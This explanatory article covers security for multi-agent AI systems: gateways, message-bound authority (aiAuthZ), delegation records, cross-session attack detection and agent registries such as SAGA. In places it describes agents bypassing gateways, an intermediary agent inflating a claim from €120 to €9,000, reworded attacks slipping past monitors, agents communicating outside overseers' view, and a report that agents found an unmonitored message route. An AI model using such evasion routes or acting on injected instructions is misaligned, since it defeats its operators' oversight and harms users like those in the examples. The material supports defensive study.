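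A loop can continue without increasing the call depth. For example, the assistant might send the flight agent the same question repeatedly, and each call would have a depth of 1. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a loop of this kind in a real project. The program kept calling the model as long as its replies included another web search request, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each round added text to the conversation, so each call had more to process than the last.

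Researchers scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects with an automatic tool, which flagged 74 possible endless loops. They confirmed 68 of these by hand, in 47 projects. That's 0.7% of the projects, but the true share could well be higher, because the tool looks for loops visible in the code and can't find an agent that simply makes no progress. Popular agent frameworks already include step limits, but developers had left them out, set them badly, or put them where they didn't cover the repeating part. A limit at the gateway doesn't depend on each developer getting this right, provided that the repeated calls go through the gateway.

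The closest controls in agentgateway's *Release notes* for version 1.6 are dollar budgets for each API key and rate limits for each key or user. The budgets use a price list for common models, so they count the cost of running models. They wouldn't stop the flight agent from buying a $195 ticket, so Ana's travel budget would need a separate rule. Budgets per key also work badly if agents share keys. If all forty copies of the flight agent use the same key, one copy stuck in a loop can use up the budget for all of them.

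### The August 2026 security study

All of these controls depend on the gateway and the receiving service processing the same request. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. Guan, who leads security at Wyze Labs, published it on 20 August, after the project had fixed all three faults the study describes.

**Translation.** When the gateway converts a tool call into a web request, it should put each value from the agent in its own field. In older versions of agentgateway, a value could change other parts of the request, such as its address or headers. The flight agent could then make a request that the rules did not cover. A researcher had earlier found the same weakness in four gateways written in different programming languages. Version 0.12.0 encodes the values to keep them in their fields and accepts only headers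 listed in the service's published description. OSV's *CVE-2026-29791* (2026), the public record of the fault, rates it medium, at 4.9 out of 10.

To save memory, the gateway limits how much of a request body it reads for inspection. Before version 1.4.0, it gave a security rule only the first part of an oversized body, without warning that the rest was missing, and then forwarded the whole request. A rule that searched for a forbidden value could miss it if it appeared later in the body. Since that version, a rule gets the body only if the gateway has read all of it, and otherwise the rule fails with an error.

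Even with this repair, if a rule of the form "refuse when the body contains X" fails, the gateway doesn't refuse the request. An operator who upgraded to 1.4.0 but kept such rules could easily, and wrongly, believe that the problem was gone. The documentation recommends writing these rules as "allow only when the body does not contain X", so that a failure blocks the request. For MCP, version 1.6 also rejects any request body above the limit.

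**Session reuse.** In the older version of MCP, a client could continue an existing session by sending its identifier. The gateway took the connection from the session but the rules from the new request, without checking that both belonged to the same service. A client could therefore reach a restricted service under the rules for an unrestricted one. The project rated the severity of this fault 8.1 out of 10, the higher of the two ratings. Since version 1.4.0, the gateway has stored the intended service with each session and refused requests that don't match it.

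The July revision of MCP has no protocol sessions, so the third fault can't occur there, but companies with older clients still need the check. The revision also adds request headers, which the Agentic AI Foundation promotes as a way to apply policy without reading the body. These headers avoid some of the trouble with long requests, but they create another possible mismatch. The header and the body can specify different operations, so a server has to make sure they agree.

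The study closely examines three paths through one product, and Guan acknowledges that these cover only part of what a gateway protects. It appeared on the website of the foundation that hosts the project, and it praises the developers. Still, Guan reproduced the session fault and the project confirmed it, so the findings seem solid. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a similar problem in another gateway, Envoy AI Gateway, where inconsistent handling of upper and lower case could alter MCP messages and potentially bypass security controls.

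### Failure, delay, logs and bad purposes

A central gateway is a single point of failure. Roitman's alternative is a small gateway next to each agent, with a central one for shared matters such as budgets. This makes local checks faster, but more gateways can then miss a revocation.

The operator also has to decide what happens when a supporting service fails. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that refuses every action if it can't store the evidence for it. Agentgateway lets the operator choose whether to forward requests when an outside processing service is down. For Ana's flight search, forwarding is probably fine. For payments, refusing purchases for a few minutes would be much better than letting them through unchecked.

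There is little good evidence about how much delay the gateway adds. The sample log for the A2A test shows a total of 1 millisecond, but the agent was trivial and ran on the same machine. A sample line in agentgateway's *View and customize logs* shows a request to a language model that took 2,488 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds at the gateway would hardly matter by comparison. Slow outside services are a bigger concern. By default, version 1.6 waits up to 2 seconds for an authorisation service and up to 10 seconds each for rate-limit and processing services. A request that needs all three could in principle spend 22 seconds waiting. None of these figures is a benchmark, and "high-performance" is the project's own description of its gateway.

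With one setting, agentgateway also logs the full prompts and replies. That would help the company find out why the flight agent picked the wrong week, but anyone who broke into the log could read about Ana's medical condition and her job interview. Kube Agentic Networking suggests storing a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that can confirm a copy of the text but doesn't contain it. This protects Ana better, but it doesn't help reconstruct what happened unless someone kept the original prompt. It would make sense for most companies to log the arguments of payments in full and much less about searches.

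Even a gateway without faults or outages will approve a well-formed request with a bad purpose. It would forward the purchase of the $195 ticket for the wrong week and log a success, because nothing in the flight agent's request shows which week Ana asked for. Roitman notes that a gateway can't apply rules to an agent's reasoning, to what it reads from memory, or to what it does inside a sandbox where it runs code. A gateway also can't control messages that take another route, such as the one the OpenAI agents found in July 2026.

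## Tying each action in a session to a verified request

A gateway can check the flight agent's credentials, but they don't show whose request the agent is working on. This matters mainly when the assistant has more than one user. Suppose Ana adds her brother Tom to the chat where she is planning the Lisbon trip, and Tom types that Ana has approved a €1,400 suite. The model receives both people's messages as text in one conversation, and the text alone doesn't prove who wrote what. The agent's software could report to the gateway that the request came from Ana, but somebody may have tricked or tampered with that software.

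Session anchoring ties each action to a request that the gateway itself has verified. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that does this for every tool call. The gateway runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a tricked agent can't rewrite the rules or steal the keys.

### How aiAuthZ verifies a message

The design has three parties. A user is either the person an agent acts for or a designated system identity. Each user has a secret key and one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system. The service is the agent's software, which logs in with a token that represents only the software. The admin issues tokens, sets the policy and exports the log.

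When Ana sends a message, her app attaches a keyed hash, a fingerprint that only someone with the right secret key can compute. The hash covers Ana's identifier, the session's identifier, a fingerprint of the text, the time, and a random number for one-time use, called a nonce. The gateway has a copy of Ana's key and makes three checks:

1. The time must fall within a set window, by default 300 seconds.
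2. The gateway computes the keyed hash itself, and the two must match. If Tom puts Ana's name on his own message, they won't.
3. The nonce must be new. Otherwise somebody could copy Ana's message and send it again within the 300 seconds.

A message that passes verification becomes the session's active message for a limited time, and its sender becomes the active user. Every tool call must include the active message's identifier, and the gateway applies the active user's rights to the call. An agent's authority therefore comes from the latest verified human message, not from a login that may be hours old or a web page the agent has just read.

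The gateway then checks the user's role, the call's arguments (such as file paths, web addresses and recipients) and the number of recent calls. Under the default policy, only owners can use the shell, files and email.

### Ana and Tom in one session

Kodathala gives two conflicting rules for handling a second person in a session. In the design overview, the active user is whoever sent the latest verified message. In the detailed rules, the session belongs to whoever sent its first verified message, and the gateway rejects messages from anyone else.

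| Event | Latest sender is active | Session belongs to first sender |
|---|---|---|
| Ana sends message 1, asking for a flight | Ana and message 1 become active | Same |
| Agent searches, citing message 1 | Allowed, with Ana's rights | Same |
| Tom sends message 2 about the suite | Tom and message 2 become active | Rejected, so Ana and message 1 stay active |
| Agent tries to pay, citing message 2 | Refused, because guests can't pay | Refused, because message 2 is not active |
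| Agent tries to pay, citing message 1 | Refused, because message 1 is out of date | Checked against Ana's rights, so it may go through |

The last row shows a risk in the stricter rule. The gateway has rejected Tom's message, but the agent may still read his words in the shared chat or a document. If the agent acts on them and cites message 1, the payment counts as Ana's. Kodathala concedes that the link doesn't stop a trick that uses the active user's own authority. Only Ana's limits, such as a list of approved payees, could then stop the payment. Tom would be better off with his own session, where every call runs with a guest's rights.

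The rule about older messages can also tie an action to the wrong request when Ana is alone. If she asks for a flight and then adds "check trains too", the second message becomes active. The agent must cite it even when paying for the flight, so the log ties the payment to a message about trains. The link establishes that Ana was recently present and what she may do, but not that she asked for this purchase. A tighter scheme would have her approve the purchase itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one called SUDP, which binds a user's approval to a standardised description of one operation.

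### How well it worked

Kodathala first tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers interacted with live agents that had email, chat and files. Kodathala ran each attack five times on each model and counted a dangerous tool call in any run as an attempt. One model, Fable 5, refused all eight attacks. The lowest refusal rate among the fully tested models was 38%, and the most expensive model, Opus 4.8, refused only half. Of the 116 combinations of model and attack, 44 produced a dangerous call.

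With the gateway in place, none of those calls succeeded. This is a modest result, because the test treated the caller as a non-owner and every attack needed a tool reserved for owners. Kodathala admits that a policy that denies a tool will obviously block calls to it, and says the useful finding is that the outcome no longer depends on the model.

A comparison on nine case studies from the same corpus is more informative about identity. The full design blocked all nine attacks. A version that checked only the arguments of each call blocked four and missed the five in which an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. A version with only delegation tokens blocked none, but this is a weak comparison because such tokens are meant to work alongside a separate policy engine. Kodathala also rebuilt the logic of the two rival designs instead of running their code.

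The gateway also refused some legitimate work. On a set of banking tasks, the share completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80% for both models tested, because the policy blocked a first payment to a new payee. The gateway stopped seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it did so using the payee list, without relying on per-message identity. The attacks never succeeded on either model, even without the gateway.

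Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a model call. This time covers only the decision itself, so a network trip to a separate machine would add to it. The software passed all 58 of its unit tests, and a live gateway refused all four dangerous calls that a model sent over MCP.

The biggest practical limit is that an agent can bypass the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in shell, file and web tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a call that bypasses it can't reach anything that requires them. The keyed hash also can't settle a dispute with the gateway's operator, who holds a copy of Ana's key and could have forged her message. All of this evidence comes from one author testing his own design, and he didn't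 compare it directly with defences that run inside the agent's program.

### When the agent hands work to a sub-agent

None of aiAuthZ's three parties represents a sub-agent. If the assistant gives the flight agent the session identifier, the active message's identifier and access to the gateway, the flight agent's calls count as Ana's, and the gateway can't distinguish them from the assistant's own. Without all three, the flight agent's calls fail.

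In practice, the link between an action and the user's request is often lost earlier. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an orchestrator that summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Otsuka and colleagues add that an encrypted connection authenticates only its two ends, so a service further along can't identify the original caller.

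*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a record that travels with the task. Ana's approval goes into a signed token together with the session's identifier, and each agent that receives the task adds an entry. Every new signature covers all the earlier entries, so nobody can change or remove one without detection. To check the whole chain, a recipient needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the current time. This record goes further than the nested actors in a delegated token, but in the first version the issuer's key signs every entry, so an entry shows that the issuer recorded a step, not that the flight agent took it. HDP also records the limits that Ana set, but it doesn't enforce them.

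*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment that tested a chain of this kind under attack. A patient's agent passed a made-up medical claim to a hospital's agent, which passed it to an insurer's agent. Each request carried a signature from its immediate sender and separate evidence of the original authority. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks. The attack it accepted, in a test of a single component, added permission to approve the reimbursement to the permissions the patient's agent had passed on. The component checked that the right agents were in the chain but not whether their permissions had grown.

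In a separate test, the hospital's agent had the secret key that protected the evidence of authority, because every component that created or checked the evidence shared that key. The agent raised the maximum claim from €120 to €9,000, computed a new keyed hash, and passed every check. The hash proved only that someone with the key had written the figure. In aiAuthZ, agents don't get users' keys, so the flight agent couldn't do this to Ana. But extending such a scheme along a chain by sharing keys would create the same vulnerability. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's own signature throughout, or using tokens whose permissions an intermediary can narrow but not widen. Their full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, excluding network time, and increased the data sent from 513 to 3,870 bytes.

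### Harm spread over several sessions

A series of calls can cause harm even when each call is permitted. *Bounded Agents* argues that the safety of an action depends on what has already happened in the session, and sometimes one session isn't enough to judge it. For example, someone could ask a company's support agent for one employee's job title in each of two hundred conversations, then use the answers to put together the company's organisation chart. Each question is harmless on its own, so a checker that starts afresh with each conversation wouldn't flag any of them.

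*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, April 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem. Each of its 54 scenarios involves one of seven kinds of agent, such as customer support or code review, and includes a written list of what that agent may and may not do. There are 26 scenarios with an attack, 14 with ordinary work, and 14 with harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Hand-written plans divide each attack into stages. A language model then wrote each session without seeing the others, and software padded the messages with realistic material.

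In this first version, a model that judged each session alone caught all 26 attacks, so a cross-session detector could not catch any more. Azarafrooz therefore made a second version, in which a stronger model reworded the 113 sessions that the judge had flagged. The stronger model had up to six attempts at each session and had to keep details that connect the sessions, such as file paths and tool names. It got 90 of the 113 sessions past the judge. The paper gives the number of fully disguised attacks as 14 in some places and 12 in others, but only 12 is consistent with the results.

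Three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, were then run on both versions. One judged each session alone, one read the full log of all sessions in order, and one read a buffer of up to 50 entries that a ranking program scored as most telling. The harmless scenarios were the same in both versions.

| Detector | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, lookalikes |
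|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of 50 | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Reading the full log helped surprisingly little. It reduced false alarms from 12 to 7. On the reworded version, it caught 5 of the 12 attacks that the single-session judge missed, but missed 6 that the judge caught. An operator who acted on an alarm from either detector would catch 19 of the 26 attacks, but would also get at least 12 false alarms in 28 harmless scenarios.

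Reading the full logs also used about 2.8 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) for the 54 scenarios, or around 51,000 each. No log filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so cut-off logs do not explain the missed attacks. Azarafrooz attributes the misses to the large amount of harmless text around the attack and to rewording that presented the sessions as authorised work. This detector also produces a result only after all the sessions have ended, so it is better suited to reconstructing attacks than to preventing them.

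The buffer did best, but it's not clear why. The attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages, so if each entry holds one message, a buffer of 50 could hold them all. Its advantage could come from the way the ranking program merges and orders messages, or from the different instructions the model received with the buffer. Five reworded attacks escaped all three detectors, including one that worked by delegating to a sub-agent and one in which several agents coordinated tacitly.

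None of these rankings is firm. Azarafrooz says that most of the differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty. The judge and the rewording model both came from Anthropic, and the scenarios are synthetic. The drop after rewording is the most believable result, since the two simpler detectors each caught around half as many cases afterward.

### Keeping records and ending a session

Any detector of this kind needs records that outlast a session. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't connect the steps of an attack that takes three months, but keeping full logs longer makes their privacy problem worse.

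aiAuthZ has a partial answer. Each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so a later change or deletion breaks the chain. When the retention period ends, the gateway erases the encrypted text, arguments and results but keeps the entry, and the chain still checks out because it was computed from a fingerprint of the text. The company can then erase what Ana wrote and still prove that it hasn't altered the history of decisions.

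That history can still reveal something about her, and anyone who can read the fingerprints could confirm a guess at a short message by hashing the guess. An insider with full control of the database could also rebuild the whole chain, unless the company regularly stores the latest hash elsewhere. Dalugoda notes that HDP's tokens may count as personal data under European law, and that removing Ana's details from a token invalidates its first signature.

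Sessions also need to end, and designs differ in how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority. In aiAuthZ, the agent's authority lapses some time after Ana stops writing. This is a safe default, but an agent that watches fares overnight would lose its permission before morning. An HDP token lasts 24 hours unless the issuer sets a shorter time, and Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive work. HDP has no list of revoked tokens, so recipients can check a token without a network connection. But if Ana changes her mind at noon, the hotel agent cannot tell this from the token at three. A rival proposal makes agents consult a central registry before every action, so revocation is faster but all work depends on the registry.

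In the older version of MCP, servers that used sessions had to store them and clean them up, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The July revision has no session to close, so each application's developers have to write their own rules for when a basket number stops working. A client can still cancel a long-running task if it has the task's handle. But MCP has dropped the command that lists tasks, because without sessions a server can't safely tell which tasks to show to whom. If Ana's assistant crashes and loses the handle of a hotel search, it can't get a list of running tasks from the server.

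It therefore makes sense to block new calls first, wait until every copy of the gateway confirms the block, cancel the running tasks, and only then delete the handles. Records of used nonces should stay until the messages they protect have expired. In the prototype that Donno and colleagues tested, a restart erased these records, so a copied request still within its time limit could have worked a second time.

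## A registry that decides which agents may talk to each other

Ana also has a calendar agent, and other people's agents write to it to arrange meetings. Each message costs her a little in model fees and could contain a hidden instruction. The measures described so far mostly limit what Ana's own agents may do and give her little control over whose agents can contact hers.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central service, called the Provider, where people register their agents and specify which other agents may contact theirs and how often. The Provider gives an agent the keys it needs to contact another agent for the first time. After that, the two agents message each other directly.

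### What an Agent Card leaves open

A2A has no registry that decides which agents may talk to each other. Each agent publishes a card. *LDP* (Prakash, 2026) lists seven fields on the card: name, description, version, web address, skills, authentication methods and supported protocols. The card for Ana's calendar agent might list the skills "find a free slot" and "book a meeting".

None of these fields could hold a rule such as "my colleague Ben may arrange three meetings". Ana's agent can still turn Ben's agent away after it logs in, if the developer built such a check. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the card's contents are self-declared. Even a signed card doesn't prove that the agent has the skills it lists.

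### Registering Ana and her agent

In SAGA, Ana registers herself first. She uses her email address as her identifier, chooses a passphrase and creates a key pair for signatures. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for which key belongs to whom, certifies her public key. The Provider then uses an outside identity service to confirm who she is and that she is human. This check is supposed to stop agents from registering other agents.

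Next she registers the calendar agent under a name such as "ana@firm.com:calendar", with its device and network address. The agent needs three kinds of keys:

- a key pair for secure connections,
- a long-term "access control" key pair, which it uses when it contacts others,
- a batch of one-time key pairs, each good for one first contact by somebody else's agent.

The Provider gets the public half of each key pair, and the agent keeps the secret half. Ana signs the agent's details and every one-time key, so the Provider can't alter them without detection. The Provider checks all this, stores the record and signs it in return.

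Finally, Ana sets a contact policy, a list of rules that each combine a pattern with a budget of one-time keys:

| Who may make contact | Budget |
|---|---|
| ben@firm.com:calendar | 3 |
| *@firm.com:calendar | 1 |

The asterisk stands for anyone. When several rules match, the most specific one applies, so Ben's calendar agent can get three keys and any other colleague's calendar agent can get one. An agent that matches no rule gets no keys.

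A broad rule can give out more keys than its budget suggests, because the Provider keeps a separate count for each pair of agents. If Ana gave "ben@firm.com:*" a budget of 3 and Ben registered ten agents, they could collect 30 keys between them. Those keys would come from the same batch everyone else uses, so Ben's agents could use up the keys Ana meant for other colleagues.

### The first contact

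Suppose Ben's calendar agent wants to arrange a meeting with Ana:

1. Ben's agent asks the Provider for access to Ana's agent.
2. The Provider checks Ana's rules and the number of keys Ben's agent has left. If both allow it, the Provider sends the address and certificates of Ana's agent and one one-time key, and lowers the count by one.
3. Ben's agent checks Ana's signatures on the address and the key.
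4. Ben's agent connects directly to Ana's, and each checks the other's certificate. Ben's agent then sends the one-time key and the Provider's signature on its own registration.
5. If these are valid, the two agents compute a shared secret. Ana's agent uses it to encrypt an access token, which it sends to Ben's agent.
6. Ben's agent attaches the token to every further message.

The shared secret comes from Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method from the 1970s that lets two parties compute the same secret number without sending it. Each party has its own secret number and a public number computed from it. Each combines its own secret number with the other's public number, and both get the same result.

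A toy version uses powers of 5 and keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If Ben's secret is 3, his public number is 10, because 5³ = 125 leaves a remainder of 10. If Ana's secret is 7, her public number is 17. Ben computes 17³ and Ana computes 10⁷, and both get a remainder of 14. An eavesdropper who sees 10 and 17 could find the secrets by trial and error because the numbers are so small. Real systems use enormous numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to find the secrets from those on an ordinary computer.

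In the paper's notation, A is the receiving agent (Ana's) and B is the initiating agent (Ben's). OTK and SOTK are the public and secret halves of a one-time key, and PAC and SAC are those of an access control key. The two agents compute:

```
DH(SOTK_A, PAC_B) = DH(SAC_B, OTK_A)
SDHK  = KDF(the result)
token = Enc_SDHK(N, T_issued, T_expire, Q_max, PAC_B)
```

Ana's agent computes the left side of the first line and Ben's agent computes the right side. The function KDF turns the result into an encryption key, SDHK. The token contains a random number N, its issue and expiry times, the maximum number of requests Q_max, and the public access control key of Ben's agent. Including this key prevents a different agent from using the token unless it also has the keys of Ben's agent.

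### Reaching the limit and withdrawing consent

If each token lasts an hour and covers 10 messages, one token should normally be enough to schedule a meeting, since the initiating agent sends five messages in the sample scheduling conversation printed by Syros and colleagues. Both agents discard the token when the task is finished.

| Event | Keys left for Ben's agent |
|---|---|
| Monday: Ben's agent arranges a meeting with 5 messages | 2 |
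| Tuesday: a difficult meeting takes 14 messages and therefore two tokens | 0 |
| Wednesday: Ben's agent asks for another key, and the Provider refuses | 0 |
| Thursday, 9:00: Ana resets the count | 3 |
| Thursday, 10:00: Ben's agent gets a new token and sends 2 messages | 2 |
| Thursday, 10:10: Ana blocks Ben's agent | None available |

The budget doesn't refill over time, so Ben has to ask Ana for more on Wednesday. Until she resets it, his agent can send at most 3 × 10 = 30 messages.

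On Thursday, Ana has to add a rule that blocks Ben's agent. If she only deleted the rule for that agent, it would still match the rule for the whole company. The block stops the Provider from issuing new keys, but Ben's agent still has a token with 8 messages and 50 minutes left. According to the protocol, Ana's agent checks only who the token is for, when it expires and how many messages have used it, so all 8 messages would pass.

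According to the paper's security analysis, a token stops working when the user removes its holder from the contact list, but no step in the protocol checks the list again. Ana's agent keeps a copy of every token, so a developer could easily make it delete its copy of Ben's token when she blocks him. Without this change, blocking Ben takes effect only when his current token expires.

### Overhead and capacity

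Syros and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on three tasks, all of which the agents completed. Two calendar agents found a free slot and booked it, two email agents compiled a joint expense report, and two writing agents, one with expertise in law and the other in machine learning, wrote a blog post together.

| Task | Model | Time without SAGA | Added by SAGA | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
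| Meeting | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Expense report | GPT-4.1 | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Blog post | Qwen-2.5 72B | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

These figures assume one agent in Asia, one in Europe, the Provider on the US west coast, and 10 requests per token. The network delays are estimates based on public measurements of traffic between regions. Most of the 0.165 seconds is spent on the trip to the Provider, since the cryptography takes about 7 milliseconds.

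The added delay depends on how often an agent has to return to the Provider for a key. For *m* requests, the paper gives the delay as (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × *m*/Q_max, with the fraction rounded up and Q_max being the number of requests allowed per token. At 0.165 seconds per visit, 100 requests would add 1.65 seconds with 10 requests per token and 16.5 seconds with one. Even 16.5 seconds over 100 requests is tolerable when each reply from the model takes several seconds.

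Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026) say in their slides for the NDSS security conference, also titled *SAGA*, that a Provider spread over seven groups of servers could support about 270 million agents. That number appears to assume tokens that last 24 hours, because the slides report 100,000 to 200,000 key operations a minute, and 187,500 a minute for a full day comes to 270 million. With one-minute tokens, the same servers could support fewer than 200,000 agents. The 24-hour tokens that allow the larger number also slow revocation, since a blocked agent could keep using its token for up to a day.

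### Eight attacks

The prototype also faced eight kinds of attack by a malicious agent:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Connects without a valid certificate | Ana's agent refuses the connection |
| Connects without a one-time key or token | Ana's agent ends the session |
| Uses an expired or used-up token | Ana's agent ends the session |
| Presents another agent's registration as its own | The signature check fails |
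| Uses a token issued to another agent | The key in the token doesn't match |
| Requests a key without being on Ana's list | The Provider refuses |
| Tries to register copies of itself | The check for a human stops it |
| Uses its own valid token | Accepted until the token runs out |

The slides list all eight as mitigated, but SAGA only limits how long the last attack can continue. Syros and colleagues also assume that attackers can't steal users' login details, get past the human check or break the encryption, which excludes many real attacks.

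If Ben's agent makes unregistered copies of itself and gives them its keys, the copies also share its budget, which limits the damage they can do. But because they use the same keys, Ana can't tell which copy wrote to her.

### What later designs changed

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, May 2026) objects that SAGA's policies cover only the requests an agent receives from other agents. MAGIQ also lets Ana decide which agents hers may contact. She can limit the number of sessions, the number of messages each side sends in a session, and the time an agent may be active. An orchestrator that works with many agents also has an overall budget of messages and time. In SAGA, an orchestrator allowed to send 30 messages to each of ten agents could send 300, because nothing caps the total.

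MAGIQ counts messages with a hash chain. The agent starts with a random secret and hashes it repeatedly, say ten times. Its owner signs the final value, which the agent sends to the recipient. With its first message, the agent reveals the ninth value, and the recipient checks that hashing it gives the tenth. With its second message, the agent reveals the eighth value, and so on. After ten messages, it has no values left to reveal. The recipient can't work out the next value because reversing a hash is practically impossible.

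MAGIQ also ties each message to its sender, so if Ben's agent tricks Ana's into doing something harmful, Ana can prove who asked for it. In SAGA, a token shows only that Ben's agent had permission to write to Ana's.

MAGIQ's other change is to use hashes and other methods that should withstand a quantum computer. A large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem behind Diffie-Hellman, and draft guidance from NIST would retire Diffie-Hellman and similar methods by 2035. Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ's security in a formal model, although the proof assumes a trustworthy certificate authority and a Provider that follows the rules.

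InterSAGE, from August 2026, is mainly about what agents may do once they are in contact. Permissions pass from the developer through the operator to the running agent, and each stage can remove some but never add any. For example, a developer might allow a calendar agent to read calendars, book meetings and send email. If the operator removes email, no later policy change can restore it, because the agent's signed credential doesn't include it. OAuth's token exchange leaves each server to decide whether to forbid added permissions. InterSAGE also replaces the self-declared card with one that separately certifies the developer, the code, the operator and the setting in which the agent runs.

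LDP, from March 2026, puts more than 20 fields on its identity card, including the model's version, its cost, the principal and the rules for handling data. Two agents then open a "governed session". The caller introduces itself, the other agent states what it supports, the caller proposes terms such as a cost limit and a level of auditing, and the other agent accepts or adjusts them. Both keep the context, so the caller doesn't have to resend the whole conversation each round. Prakash found that this removed 39% of the token overhead after ten rounds, compared with an A2A setup that did resend it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to A2A, which has context identifiers that can link related tasks.

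The richer cards did not produce better work. In 30 tasks shared among three small models on one computer, answers averaged 6.8 out of 10 with LDP, 7.4 with A2A-style matching by skill, and 7.0 with random choice. None of the differences was statistically significant. In a separate test, unreliable confidence scores made combined answers worse than having no scores, which is a good reason to distrust any card on which an agent rates itself. LDP also detected 96% of attacks, against 6% for A2A, but the attacks were simulated, and Prakash says the result reflects the protocols' design.

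These projects are at very different stages:

| Project | Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Deployed standard | Production use, as reported by its foundation |
| SAGA | Prototype with public code | Three tasks, eight attacks, server measurements |
| MAGIQ | Prototype | Security proofs and overhead measurements |
| LDP | Prototype | Small tests on one computer, simulated attacks |
| InterSAGE | Design | Proofs and benchmarks deferred to later papers |

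### If the Provider is dishonest

SAGA depends on a Provider that follows the protocol. Even an honest Provider learns who contacts whom, but it can't read the agents' messages because it has none of their secret keys. In a follow-up study, *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026), two of SAGA's designers and a third researcher showed that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking who they are, leak their email addresses, and hand out keys against Ana's rules. It could also confirm that it had blocked Ben's agent without doing so.

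The prototype's certificate authority runs as part of the Provider, so anyone who takes over the Provider could probably also certify a false key in Ana's name.

Laws and colleagues propose four remedies. The strongest runs the Provider on several servers that must agree on every step. It needs four servers to withstand one that is dishonest, or three to withstand one that only crashes. The messages between servers reduce throughput for the most common requests to about 1% of SAGA's. A hybrid therefore reserves this protection for the most sensitive agents, with at least twice SAGA's delay.

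The third remedy compares the Provider's traffic with its database and keeps about 95% of the throughput. It relies on the cloud operator to collect logs honestly, so it moves some of the trust to another company.

The last remedy, which keeps about 85%, lets users test the Provider. For example, an auditor registers two agents that may not contact each other and checks that the Provider keeps them apart. If the Provider cheats on a share α of requests, and the auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds, each certain to reveal cheating when it occurs, the average time to detection is δ/(1 − (1 − α)^*m*). With four checks every 15 seconds, the auditor would catch a Provider that cheats on 10% of requests in about 44 seconds on average, and one that cheats on 1% in a little over six minutes.

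This calculation assumes that the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that cheats only when Ben's agent contacts Ana's would pass every test that other users run, and Ana might not catch it with new test agents either. Neither the auditing nor the agreement between servers would stop the Provider from leaking private data.

### What the agents say to each other

A contact policy controls whether Ben's agent may write to Ana's, but not what it writes. A single message can carry a malicious instruction, so a budget of 30 offers little protection against the first one. Syros and colleagues list defence against prompt injection as a non-goal in their slides, and in the paper they recommend combining SAGA with other defences. They also argue that budgets and blocking keep an attack from spreading widely. This is plausible if somebody notices the attack early, but SAGA can't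 detect it. A registry also wouldn't stop agents with valid tokens from openly agreeing on prices.

An even more important limit for a supervisor is that SAGA protects agents only from unwanted contact. The receiving agent's software checks each token, so if Ben's and Ana's agents are both willing to talk without one, they can connect directly or leave notes in a shared file, and the Provider will have no record of it. A company could force its own agents' traffic through a gateway that refuses any connection the Provider hasn't approved, but this would bring back the central bottleneck that SAGA avoids, and the gateway would still have to cover the shared files.

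## Errors and lost roles that spread between agents

Suppose Ana's agents all have valid tokens and permission to contact each other, and nobody is attacking them. The airline's search tool shows that her flight to Lisbon lands at 23:40, but the flight agent writes 13:40 in its message to the orchestrator. The hotel agent then books a room without late check-in, and a tour agent books a walk at 16:00. A gateway and a registry would let all of this through, because each agent had permission for everything it did.

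### Twenty steps at 98%

Long jobs can fail often even when each step is reliable. If a job has 20 steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

If a checker examines every step and repairs 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.4%, and the 20-step job succeeds with probability 0.996²⁰, or about 92%.

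That calculation assumes the checker is equally good at catching every kind of error. If the worker and the checker run on the same model, they may well misread the same sentence in the same way. Suppose the checker never catches a mistake it would have made itself, but still catches 80% of the others:

| Share of the worker's errors that the checker would also make | Errors left per step | Chance that the job succeeds |
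|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 92% |
| 25% | 0.8% | 85% |
| 50% | 1.2% | 79% |
| 75% | 1.6% | 72% |
| All | 2.0% | 67% |

If an agent and its checker share half their errors, the gain from the checker shrinks from 25 percentage points to 12, and if they share all their errors, it falls to zero.

Dependence between the steps has the opposite effect. If the errors cluster in a few hard jobs, more of the other jobs come out entirely right. In the extreme case, all the errors fall in the same 2% of jobs, and 98% of jobs succeed. The 67% therefore only illustrates how errors add up, and a real system could do better or worse.

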